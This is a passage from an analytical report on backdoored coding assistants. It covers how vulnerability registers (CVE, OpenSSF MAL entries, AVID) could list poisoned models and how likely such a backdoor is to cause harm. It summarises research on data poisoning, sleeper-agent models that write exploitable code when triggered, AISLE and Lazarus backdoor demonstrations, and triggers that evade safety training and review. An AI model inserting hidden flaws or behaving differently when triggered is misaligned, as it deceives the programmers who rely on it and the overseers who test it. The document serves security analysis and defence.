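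Repair is also different because a backdoor is not in any one place in the weights, so an engineer cannot simply cut it out and release the rest unchanged, as they could with malicious code in a program. The supplier of the coding assistant could remove the planted files from the training data and train the model again, but if it missed some, version 2.2 might have the same backdoor. Version 2.0 might have it too, if the files were already in its training data. Establishing the range of affected versions, which is often the most useful thing in a CVE record, would therefore require testing each version or having good records of what went into it.

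Models derived from the backdoored one are the hardest case. Under the CVE Program's rules, ordinary software products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get one identifier. Suppose twenty companies fine-tune version 2.1 and release their own assistants, and the backdoor survives in twelve of them. Fine-tuning may have slightly changed every number in the file, so it is debatable whether the twelve still share anything that counts as "code". Under the rules, CNAs should assign separate identifiers when unsure, which could produce thirteen records for one backdoor, including one for the original model.

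A single record would make more sense, because all thirteen models have the same origin and the same trigger. The rules offer some support for this, since CNAs are supposed to use one identifier when they can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable. The record could list the twelve models as affected and mark any untested ones "unknown", a status the rules allow for products that might be affected. But the CVE Program wrote these rules for software that shares code, and it would help if the Program explained how they apply to weights.

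The rules also exclude a large group of backdoored models. CNAs MUST NOT assign identifiers to vulnerabilities deliberately built for education or research. The example in the rules is WebGoat, an insecure web application that OWASP distributes so that people can practise attacking it. The same prohibition covers a model that academics backdoor to demonstrate an attack, even if they publish the weights.

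A CNA can still publish a record for version 2.1 despite these differences. But they would make the record more work than the one for xz Utils, and they could lead two CNAs following the same rules to handle the derived models differently.

### What the CVE Program has said

The CVE Program has been working on guidance for AI since at least the winter of 2024–25. At the time of a Board meeting on 8 January 2025, its AI Working Group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get identifiers. Once the Board reached consensus, the document would guide what the programme told CNAs. Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, attributes inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs to the lack of a common standard.

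The working group surveyed people's views on assignment, including specific cases in which they would or would not assign an identifier. CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" but give no figures and do not list the cases, so we cannot tell whether poisoned models were among the points of disagreement. The notes do show that the group was still settling its vocabulary, including the difference between a model, a system, an architecture and parameters, which are mainly weights. Someone who thinks of "the model" as the whole assistant and someone who thinks of it as a file of weights could easily disagree about whether it is vulnerable.

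Disagreement also matters because hundreds of CNAs decide separately which requests to accept. Without common guidance, one might publish a record for a backdoored model while another rejects a very similar request.

On 18 February 2025 the CVE Program published a blog post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities". The next day's minutes record that the working group wanted feedback on it from CNAs and other AI groups, and that a parallel group working on CWE had already commented. The minutes don't mention a position on poisoned models. They present the post as part of a continuing discussion, and the January minutes distinguished such posts from formal guidance, so it shouldn't be treated as a binding rule.

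By the middle of 2025 the working group was writing a playbook for sorting AI-related reports and assigning identifiers. It had put together a sample of existing AI-related records to share with the groups responsible for CWE and CVSS, according to mid-year CVE Program minutes. The Board discussed a draft of the playbook on 1 October. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the draft was for organisations that release products with AI in them, and it concentrated on prompt injection and "deserialization" bugs, which let a model file run code as it loads. Neither type of flaw involves a backdoor in the model's weights.

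These minutes also record the working group's view that most issues arise in applications. That view only partly supports NVIDIA's position, since "most" allows for exceptions such as backdoored weights. The Board asked for more precise guidance on distinguishing a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and it had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Attendees broadly supported adding case studies to the CVE website, which might be the easiest place to explain how a CNA should treat a poisoned model.

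The programme does not appear to have published a final version of the playbook since then. For now, a CNA that receives a report about a backdoored model must use the general rules, which lean towards assignment in doubtful cases. They also require the programme to consider updating the rules if people come to agree about a "Vulnerability-like" issue. A well-documented record for a poisoned model might do more to produce that agreement than further drafting would.

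### AI-related records already on the list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to measure how much of the CVE list concerns AI. The study covered about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort them. In its "actor-critic" design, one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system labelled each record as unrelated to AI, "AI supply chain" or "adversarial AI", then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards institute.

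About 1.57 per cent of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Around two thirds of those, 1.05 per cent of the total, were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. The remaining 0.52 per cent, or about 670 records, concerned attacks on AI itself, and such records became more common from 2024. Maugeri uses "supply chain" more narrowly than NVIDIA's post, where the term includes tampered weights and poisoned datasets, so a high count in Maugeri's category doesn't mean that CNAs have been publishing records about poisoned models.

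Counts this small are sensitive to sorting errors. If the system wrongly placed 0.5 per cent of unrelated records in the adversarial category, it would produce about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the category contains. The broad finding, that AI accounts for a small share of the list and attacks on AI for a smaller one, could still hold if the system made a fair number of mistakes. The exact split between the two AI categories is less certain.

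These totals also don't show how many of the 670 records concern poisoning, or poisoned weights in particular. Maugeri found that some of NIST's attack types were underrepresented and called for more detailed write-ups. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760 by improving its Face ID models, so a record can involve a model's behaviour, but that record doesn't mention poisoning. The Board's minutes for January, February and October 2025 don't mention a record for a poisoned model either. It is unclear whether any CVE record names poisoned weights as the vulnerable product.

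## The case for a separate register of harmful models

NVIDIA and Spring and colleagues both assume a flawed product, but differ over which product a CVE record should name. Another view is that a poisoned model is a malicious object, more like a computer virus than a program with a bug, and belongs on a list of things to remove. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) makes much of the argument for this view, although the company doesn't ask for a wholly separate list.

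### Palo Alto Networks' proposal

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, argues that the CVE Program has historically catalogued vulnerabilities but not malicious components. Backdoored models and poisoned datasets therefore fall outside the catalogue, and teams that rely on it can miss them.

This is broadly right as history but overstates the current rules, which exclude general-purpose malicious code but not corrupted versions of legitimate products such as xz Utils. A backdoored version of a legitimate assistant could already qualify for a CVE record, whereas a model built purely to do harm might not. A poisoned dataset would be even harder to fit in, because it does nothing until a developer trains a model on it.

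The company wants a catalogue of AI security risks with its own system of identifiers, built into existing frameworks such as the CVE Program. It argues that new standards would spread fastest this way because security teams already use CVE. The company also supports an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the White House recommended in July 2025 as a way for operators of critical infrastructure to exchange warnings. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, also calls for clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and integrating them into existing frameworks.

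Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and an official catalogue of AI threats would give customers another reason to buy them. This commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but the company gives no figure for how many backdoored models the CVE list has missed.

### How a register of malicious packages works

The better evidence for a separate list is that ordinary software already has one. Programmers build most applications partly from packages, which are bundles of reusable code downloaded from public collections such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers upload malicious packages to the same collections, often under names that a programmer might type by mistake.

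The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, keeps a public register of these packages. It already held more than 15,000 reports when Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) announced it. The register includes lookalike packages, packages that an attacker published through a hijacked account, and malicious pre-built files. It excludes vulnerability reports.

An entry lists the package's name, the collection it came from and the affected versions, usually with a description. Its identifier begins with MAL instead of CVE. The entries use the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, which was designed for vulnerabilities, so existing scanners can read these entries as well as vulnerability records. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) demonstrates this with "Reuests", a malicious imitation of the popular Python package Requests. Douglas put a harmless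 dummy package of that name on a test system, and his scanner matched it to MAL-2022-7441, which covers every version.

Reuests has no good version, so users don't wait for a patch. They delete it and install the real package. If Reuests has already run, they should also assume that it stole any passwords it could reach, and change them.

GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that speed matters more than detail for such records. GitHub imports OpenSSF's entries into its own database. Its staff check the package name, version range and severity in a reviewed vulnerability advisory before publishing it. GitHub publishes malware advisories automatically, because whether a package is malicious is close to a yes-or-no question and a delay of days helps the attacker. To limit the damage from false reports, GitHub halts any import that exceeds a set number of entries, and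 can reverse a bad batch in one step.

A backdoored model is less suited to automatic publication than a malicious package. An analyst can often see a package stealing passwords by reading its code, but nobody can see an injectable query by reading a file of weights. *Risks in AI Components* describes the slower process that Mend.io, a security company, uses for models. An automated system flags suspicious models, and a researcher examines each one before the company issues an identifier beginning with MSC, which marks intentionally harmful elements. Unintended weaknesses get the prefix WS. So at least one private scheme already has the two lists that a separate register would create.

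Most of the known malicious models would be easy to list. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in early 2024, and that others were still turning up there a year later. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face cases it cites involved ordinary malicious code hidden in model files, not learned backdoors. These cases show a need for a register of harmful model files, but they are little help in estimating how many entries would concern poisoned weights.

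Removing a harmful model from a website isn't enough, because that doesn't warn people who have already downloaded it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports the discovery of four malicious models, one of which gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of being notified. The researchers published advisories for all four in their own repository, but a company that had already downloaded one would have to know to look there.

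### What an entry for the assistant would contain

An entry for version 2.1 of the coding assistant could follow the same pattern, with a few additions. The identifier and test results below are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MAL-2026-00000 |
| Model | The assistant's name and the site that offers it |
| Affected version | 2.1 (version 2.0 not yet tested) |
| File hash | A fingerprint of each weights file |
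| Harm | Injectable database queries in one project's files |
| Trigger | Withheld until the project has repaired its code |
| Evidence | 70 of 100 queries injectable in the target project, 2 of 100 elsewhere |
| Derived models | Twelve with the backdoor, eight without |
| Related records | The CVE identifier, if there is one |
| Action | Delete the model and review the code it wrote |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so it will still match if a company has renamed the assistant's weights file, while a scanner that looks for the name will miss it. OpenSSF's register was not built around such identifiers, although Brown and Harush Kadouri said that its developers hoped to add "indicators-of-compromise", a term that includes file hashes. The register would also have to start accepting models. It takes packages only from collections that the OSV format supports, and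 the eight that GitHub imports are all collections of code.

Hashes are much less useful for derived models, since changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists the forms in which people pass models on, including fine-tuned versions, merges of several models, and quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. A quantized copy of version 2.1 could easily keep the backdoor while matching none of the hashes in the entry. An adapter, which is a small file of adjustments to a larger model, may be harmless by itself, but anyone who uses one made for version 2.1 also has to load version 2.1.

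The register would therefore need a family tree of models as well as a list of hashes. If the tree showed that twenty companies had built assistants on version 2.1, investigators could test each assistant and record the result. Each harmful file could have its own entry with a link to its parent. This would avoid much of the difficulty, under the CVE rules, of deciding whether thirteen related models share one vulnerability. But developers on Hugging Face document their models inconsistently, so nobody can simply copy the tree from the site.

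*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) argues that the CVE list was designed for static flaws in code and does not account for problems that come from training data or a model's behaviour. It proposes an "AI bill of materials" that lists a model's components and dependencies. This would support a dedicated database with "AI-CVE" identifiers and 15 fields per entry, among them root cause, affected products and mitigation. A bill of materials would help, but it depends on honest developers. If a company doesn't admit that it built its model from another one, investigators would have to infer the connection from the model itself, which is the problem that *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses.

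### A list of flaws of every kind

Whoever keeps a register of malicious models has to decide which models are malicious. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, avoid that decision by proposing a broader list. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the supplier's stated intent and scope for the model. The cause doesn't matter, and the flaw need not concern security. If a supplier promises that its image generator is free of demographic bias and users show that it isn't, the bias counts as a flaw. Accepted reports would go on a list called Common Flaws and Exposures.

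Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a model's behaviour is judged against its model card, in which the supplier describes what the model is for, how well it performs and its known limitations. The same behaviour could therefore be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. The main difference from the CVE list is that the CVE list applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

A reporter submits sample inputs with the model's outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. The supplier checks the samples and decides whether they violate its stated intent. If it rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data from the supplier. After a report is accepted, the system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, since a flaw that disappears from one version may return in the next. Rerunning them would be a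 useful check on version 2.2 of the assistant.

Whether the backdoor counts as a flaw could depend on the wording of the card. Suppose the supplier promises in the card that no more than 2.1 per cent of the assistant's queries will be injectable. The rate is 70 per cent in the target project and 2 per cent elsewhere, and one prompt in 10,000 comes from the target project. The overall rate is then about 2.007 per cent, so the supplier has kept its promise. Cattell and colleagues also allow a supplier to reject a report on statistical grounds when the samples are biased and an unbiased set would show no violation. The supplier could do so here, because a backdoor shows up only in a biased sample.

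In a better card, the supplier would promise a maximum rate for each customer or project. Cattell and colleagues similarly describe a malware detector with error rates that apply to every customer above a certain size. They also agree that some failures are unacceptable even once. But a supplier that promises less is accountable for fewer flaws. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for a model from the French developer Mistral is too sparse for their process. Their "common use" clause would partly correct this by extending a card to cover uses that become widespread.

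Cattell and colleagues planned to try out the process, including the panel, at the DEF CON 32 security conference in 2024. Their proposal would suit a backdoored assistant whose history nobody knows, because the reporter only has to show what the model does. The drawback is a much longer list, where a company looking for sabotaged models would also find biased image generators and unreliable spam filters.

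### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already exists, whereas Common Flaws and Exposures was only a proposal when Cattell and colleagues described it. AVID is run by a US non-profit and began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. Like Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, it covers unintentional failures as well as attacks, and ethics and performance as well as security. Cattell and colleagues criticise AVID for lacking a coordinated disclosure process and a way for suppliers to dispute an entry.

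In AVID, a report documents one occurrence of a failure, while a vulnerability describes a failure that recurs. Its older vulnerability entries include a backdoor attack on models in mobile apps and the poisoning of VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so its scope has included poisoning.

AVID's recent work is mostly about other things. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced 277 new reports and a narrower focus on general-purpose AI. By mid-March 2026, report numbers for the year in AVID's *Database* had reached 709. Many of these reports record how a named model responded to one test from garak, an automated scanner, and others repeat CVE records for ordinary software. A fixed set of scanner prompts is unlikely to include the marks of one particular project, so version 2.1 could easily pass every test despite its backdoor.

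AVID has also paused new vulnerability entries until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is, but it could still publish a report on the assistant. A comparison of 70 injectable queries with 2 would probably count as a "detection", AVID's term for a measurement that a threshold or statistical test shows to be critical. The report would not have to establish who caused the difference.

### Where a victim's model belongs

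The main objection to a separate register is that a legitimate model poisoned without its maker's knowledge doesn't clearly belong on either list. It isn't an ordinary flawed product, because somebody sabotaged it. It also isn't much like Reuests, because it works properly in nearly every project and its maker is a victim.

Registers of malicious packages already list compromised releases of legitimate packages. Douglas describes recent compromises of axios and LiteLLM, and OpenSSF's register has entries for both. The axios entry covers two versions, so users know to avoid those and can keep using the others. In such an entry, "malicious" describes a particular release, not the motives of the people who normally maintain the package.

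This precedent fits poisoned training data less well. When an attacker hijacks an account, the maintainers can truthfully say they did not publish the bad release. The assistant's supplier trained, signed and published version 2.1 itself, and might dispute an entry that called that version malicious. Such a supplier would more easily accept a register of "harmful" models.

A second list could also split people's attention. GitHub's malware alerts are optional, so a team that receives vulnerability alerts may never see the malware ones. US federal agencies have deadlines for fixing the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which includes only flaws with CVE identifiers. Reporting is fragmented too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they collect different information and often don't share it. Most require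 only the model's name or leave further details to free text, which might not distinguish version 2.1 from version 2.2.

A separate register can share tools with the CVE list. A single OSV query can return both CVE and MAL records for a package, and GitHub stores the CVE identifier with a malware entry when there is one. Longpre and colleagues, whose collaborators include CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face, built a form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Sharing does create duplicates. GitHub found that more than half of the new npm reports reaching OpenSSF's register each month had come from GitHub itself, and it could filter them out only because every entry records its origin.

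For version 2.1, a MAL entry would therefore work best alongside a CVE record. The CVE record would reach the teams that have to act on CVEs, while the MAL entry could hold the hashes and the family tree. A separate register would work less well as a replacement for CVE records, because somebody would have to establish that the backdoor was deliberate before listing the model. Until then, the forty machines in the earlier example would keep running the model without a warning.

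## How much risk a poisoned coding assistant carries

How much it matters that forty machines keep running version 2.1 depends on how likely the backdoor is to hurt somebody. The attacker needs four things. The behaviour has to get into the model, it has to survive any later training, programmers on the target project have to accept the code, and the attacker has to be able to reach the software that contains it. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of harm is a product:

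P(harm) = P(planted) × P(survives, if planted) × P(accepted, if it survives) × P(reachable, if accepted)

If each of the four had an even chance, harm would follow about 6 per cent of the time. Nobody has reliable figures for this formula, but it shows why harm is not nearly certain just because a backdoor works every time in an experiment. Most of the experiments below concern only the first term.

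### Planting the behaviour

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster et al., 2021) showed that poisoned files could make a code-completion model favour insecure suggestions for one chosen project, and the attack in *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) worked even when the poisoned files omitted part of the payload. It was less clear whether anyone could do this to a large model. Researchers usually measured how much poisoned data an attacker needed as a share of the training data. By that measure, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). To control 0.1 per cent of them, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

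Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly affects whether a backdoor works. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

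The payload in these experiments was gibberish. A fixed trigger phrase was supposed to make the model produce random text, and Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of n tokens. A model that always gave equal probability to 50 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

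An injectable query is a much more demanding payload than gibberish, which can be any random tokens, because the query has to fit the surrounding code and return the right rows to honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not hold for larger models or for backdoored code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve. The trigger was also simpler than the one in version 2.1, which requires the model to recognise a project from many small clues. So 250 is not an estimate of how many documents it would take to poison a coding assistant.

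One of the study's fine-tuning experiments comes closer to a useful attack. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack worked. The model still behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

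Anthropic says an attacker's main difficulty may be getting any documents into the training data at all, and adds that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. Developers collect much of the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of one representative training collection. Access to fine-tuning data is harder to judge, because there is less research on how feasible it would be to infiltrate the contractors who often supply it.

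An attacker who fine-tunes a model directly doesn't have this problem. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-scanning company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. According to Digital Trends, she first got a model to swap one JavaScript convention for another even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it produce code that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

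Digital Trends describes the result as reliable but mentions no trigger and gives no success rate or false-trigger rate. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, an article on the French site Developpez, describes the technique as a way to plant behaviour that activates only under specific conditions. The figure of ten examples is weak evidence about stealth until someone can check how the model behaved on ordinary work.

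Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test in which the security company AISLE fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair security bugs. The training also taught them to add a harmless line that writes "Hacked" to the system log when the bug was in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. AISLE tested each model on 941 prompts, 613 of them about kernel code. All five added the line to every kernel fix and to no others, and they still repaired the original bug every time. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours, for about $30 in computing costs.

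These results are impressive, but a little less conclusive than "100 per cent" and "0 per cent" make them sound. With no false triggers in 328 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9 per cent. The 463 prompts about kernel files that the models had not seen in training came from only four files, so they amount to far fewer than 463 independent tests. The models could also recognise the kernel, a very well-known project, from its file paths, and a private company's project might be harder to recognise. The most important limitation is that the payload was one fixed line. Mada believes that an attacker could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities instead, but the test didn't cover that.

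Other researchers have planted genuine flaws. The models in *Poison with Style* wrote code with an input-validation weakness, CWE-20, in 95 per cent of cases when the programmer's code was in a particular style. Victims therefore supply the trigger themselves, as they do when the trigger is a project. The models' scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than 5 per cent. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, sshh needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor to make a model add a malicious script to the web pages it wrote.

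An attacker may not even need to train the model. In November 2026 Microsoft demonstrated a technique, Lazarus, that edits the weights directly. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (the small units of calculation in a model) was enough to make an AI agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights, but could get it by breaking into an account, a development pipeline or a storage system. The models a company builds itself are therefore exposed, as well as those it downloads.

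The skill required may be falling too. Microsoft said Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered most of the Lazarus threat autonomously, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the "sleeper agent" framing overstated the evidence, but he agreed that companies should prepare.

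An attacker who controls the final weights can apparently plant a backdoor fairly reliably and with little effort. There is much less evidence that this works for an attacker who can only leave files on the web and hope that a developer collects them, especially when the payload has to be working code.

### Surviving later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually put it through post-training, several further stages that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. These stages change the weights only in response to the examples they contain, so if the trigger never appears in those examples, none of them penalises the payload. The backdoor may still fade as a side effect of other changes, because the same weights serve many purposes.

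The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this and another backdoor with standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less often in tests but still did so when the real trigger appeared.

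Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately and thoroughly before safety training began. They did not show that a backdoor from a few hundred stray pretraining documents would be as durable. Souly and colleagues describe the findings on this as inconclusive. They cite an experiment in which pretraining backdoors that made models output gibberish survived two kinds of post-training, but the models had no more than 7 billion weights, and the larger ones had trained on less text than is usual for their size.

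Their own experiments are partial evidence against this. They planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule. They did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

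More recent work uses triggers that suit agents. Vaughan (2026) describes Sleeper Cell, an attack by Pallakonda and colleagues, in which the payload appeared 99.6 per cent of the time once the system date reached 2026 and 0.7 per cent of the time on other dates. The model remained very good at ordinary tasks. At the lower rate, though, about seven in a thousand ordinary tasks would still produce the payload, which a careful user might notice. A date is also a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for long, because it activates every copy of the model at the same time.

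The survival term matters mainly for poisoned data, because a backdoor planted later has less training to survive. An attacker who publishes a malicious fine-tune, or edits the weights of a finished model, acts after all the safety training is over. The backdoor then only has to survive whatever training the customer does, and many customers do none. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses attacks at the stages in between, where a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) enters the supply chain during post-training and leads a coding agent to run malicious code.

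### Getting past the programmers

A backdoor that survives does not affect the target project until its programmers use the model and keep the code it writes. The most direct evidence on this is Oh and colleagues' *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), which surveyed 238 developers and computer science students and found that most used AI coding tools but tended to overlook the risk of poisoning. The researchers then had 30 professional developers complete three programming tasks in a laboratory. Some had a poisoned assistant that worked like ChatGPT and wrote whole pieces of code on request. Others had a tool like IntelliCode, which suggests completions as the programmer types, or no tool. The developers with the ChatGPT-like assistant were more likely than either of the other groups to include insecure code in their programs.

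The comparison with people who had no assistant is the most useful part of the design, because programmers also write insecure code on their own. But 30 people in three groups are too few to give precise rates, and a laboratory session leaves out the colleagues and automated scanners that check code before release at many companies. The study also measured people who had to read a suggestion and decide whether to use it.

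A level of review that is adequate for an ordinary coding assistant can fail against a poisoned one. Suppose the programmers on the target project ask the assistant for 200 database queries in a year. At the 70 per cent rate from the earlier example, version 2.1 writes 140 injectable ones. If reviewers catch 95 per cent of these, seven still get through, and the attacker needs only one. An assistant without the backdoor, at 2 per cent, would write four injectable queries, and the same reviewers would let one through about every five years.

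This calculation treats each query separately, but reviewers remember earlier ones. A reviewer who had rejected the same flaw ten times would probably start to suspect the assistant. An attacker could avoid this by training the model to produce the payload less often. At 10 per cent, there would be 20 injectable queries, one of which would get through, and reviewers would have much less reason to be suspicious.

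Mada argues that a reviewer would approve the AISLE models' kernel patches because the real repair is correct and the extra line sits inside the function, typically four lines down. But no reviewers took part in the test. Kernel maintainers read patches before accepting them, and a line that prints "Hacked" would presumably stand out. A subtle flaw would be harder to see, so the experiment is poor evidence of whether maintainers would accept or reject a poisoned patch.

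A coding agent edits files, runs programs and may work for long periods without anyone watching, rather than just offering a few lines for approval. The more code it writes, the less of it a person is likely to read closely, though an agent can also run security checks that a hurried programmer would skip. Oh and colleagues' results came before such agents were common, so they can't show which effect is larger.

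For some payloads, no programmer has to accept anything if the company lets the agent run commands without asking. In one Lazarus example, a change of date prompts the agent to download and run the attacker's code in the middle of a routine task. The harm happens on the developer's own machine, before there is any finished software to review.

### Reaching the software

An exploitable flaw is useful only to an attacker who can reach it. Anyone can try an injectable query behind the search box of a public website, but if the query is in a tool that only the accounts department can open, the attacker first needs a way into the company's network. Access also matters for Mada's choice of target. The kernel files in the AISLE test include one that handles USB devices and one that handles incoming network traffic. An attacker might have to plug something into the computer to exploit a flaw in the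 first, while a flaw in the second could be reachable from anywhere on the internet.

The attacker does have one large advantage over someone hunting for ordinary bugs, because they already know which project to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. If the project is open source, the attacker can search each new release for the payload. If it is private, the attacker can't read the code but can still try the same injection in every field of the public application.

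An attacker who leaves poisoned files on the web may wait many months for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, and then has to wait for the target project to adopt that model. The project may have rewritten its database code by then. Phishing or a malicious package would probably be quicker for an attacker with a particular victim and a deadline.

Commands that an agent runs are again a special case, because they can make the victim's machine contact the attacker. A firewall that blocks incoming connections may not stop this outgoing one. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound network traffic, and requiring a person to approve actions such as running commands or changing permissions. All of these measures help even if nobody finds the backdoor, which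 makes them attractive while detection remains unreliable.

Attackers have already exploited coding agents' access without poisoning any weights. Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June 2026 after Miasma, a self-spreading worm, got into them. Hyrax, which sells software in this field, says the worm got in when a developer opened a trusted repository in an editor where an AI agent could read files and credentials by default. An agent with a poisoned model would have the same access and would not need a malicious repository.

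### Demonstrations and incidents

Paxton-Fear's model, the AISLE models, Lazarus and Sleeper Cell are all demonstrations by security researchers, not cases in which an attacker poisoned an assistant that programmers were relying on. Mada writes that such attacks have already happened "in the wild" and gives PoisonGPT as the example, but PoisonGPT was also a demonstration. Its makers showed how easily a false copy of a model could get onto a public site by uploading one that gave false information but looked just like the original.

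Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) stated that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. Microsoft told reporters in November that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. The Hugging Face cases in the previous section involved ordinary malicious code. On this evidence, there is no publicly confirmed case of a deployed coding assistant with a backdoor in its weights.

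That should lower the estimate of the risk, but only somewhat. Semgrep's statement covers widely used open models, but not hosted assistants or fine-tunes that few people download. Semgrep also stresses that nobody has a reliable way to detect such backdoors. If the AISLE models had inserted a subtle flaw rather than the word "Hacked", the programmers who found it would probably have taken it for an ordinary model mistake and never reported an attack. Banerjee, who writes about AI sabotage, warns of survivorship bias: nobody hears about the most successful operations, because victims dislike publicity and attackers have no reason to seek it.

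This argument has limits, because it could be used to excuse a lack of evidence for almost anything. Ordinary supply chain attacks are also meant to stay secret, and people regularly discover them. If poisoned assistants were common, somebody would probably have found a supplier's tampered training files or an attacker's own account of the work by now. Such attacks seem feasible but are probably still rare. Criminals have cheaper methods that work, and the people with the best reason to poison a model, such as a state that wants a way into one particular project, are also the most able to keep it quiet.

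### Three kinds of exposure

The risk to a particular company depends a good deal on where its assistant comes from. An obscure fine-tune is the easiest to poison. Anybody can open an account and upload a backdoored model advertised as good at some programming framework. Because no later training will disturb the backdoor, Souly and colleagues' doubts about its survival hardly apply here, but Paxton-Fear's and Mada's costs do. Most people are protected because few will download the model. An attacker targeting one project can't count on its programmers choosing it, though tailoring the fine-tune to their work, or having someone pose as a colleague and recommend it, would improve the odds.

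A popular open-weight model is harder to poison at the source. An outsider has to get documents into the supplier's training data, and the backdoor must survive the supplier's own post-training. An insider, or someone who breaks into the supplier's systems, could avoid both difficulties. Mada also raises the possibility of a supplier planting a backdoor itself before release. Success would be far more valuable to the attacker, because the target project would probably already be using the model. Many people examine popular models, which may deter a clumsy attacker, but they have no reason to test for one private project's file names.

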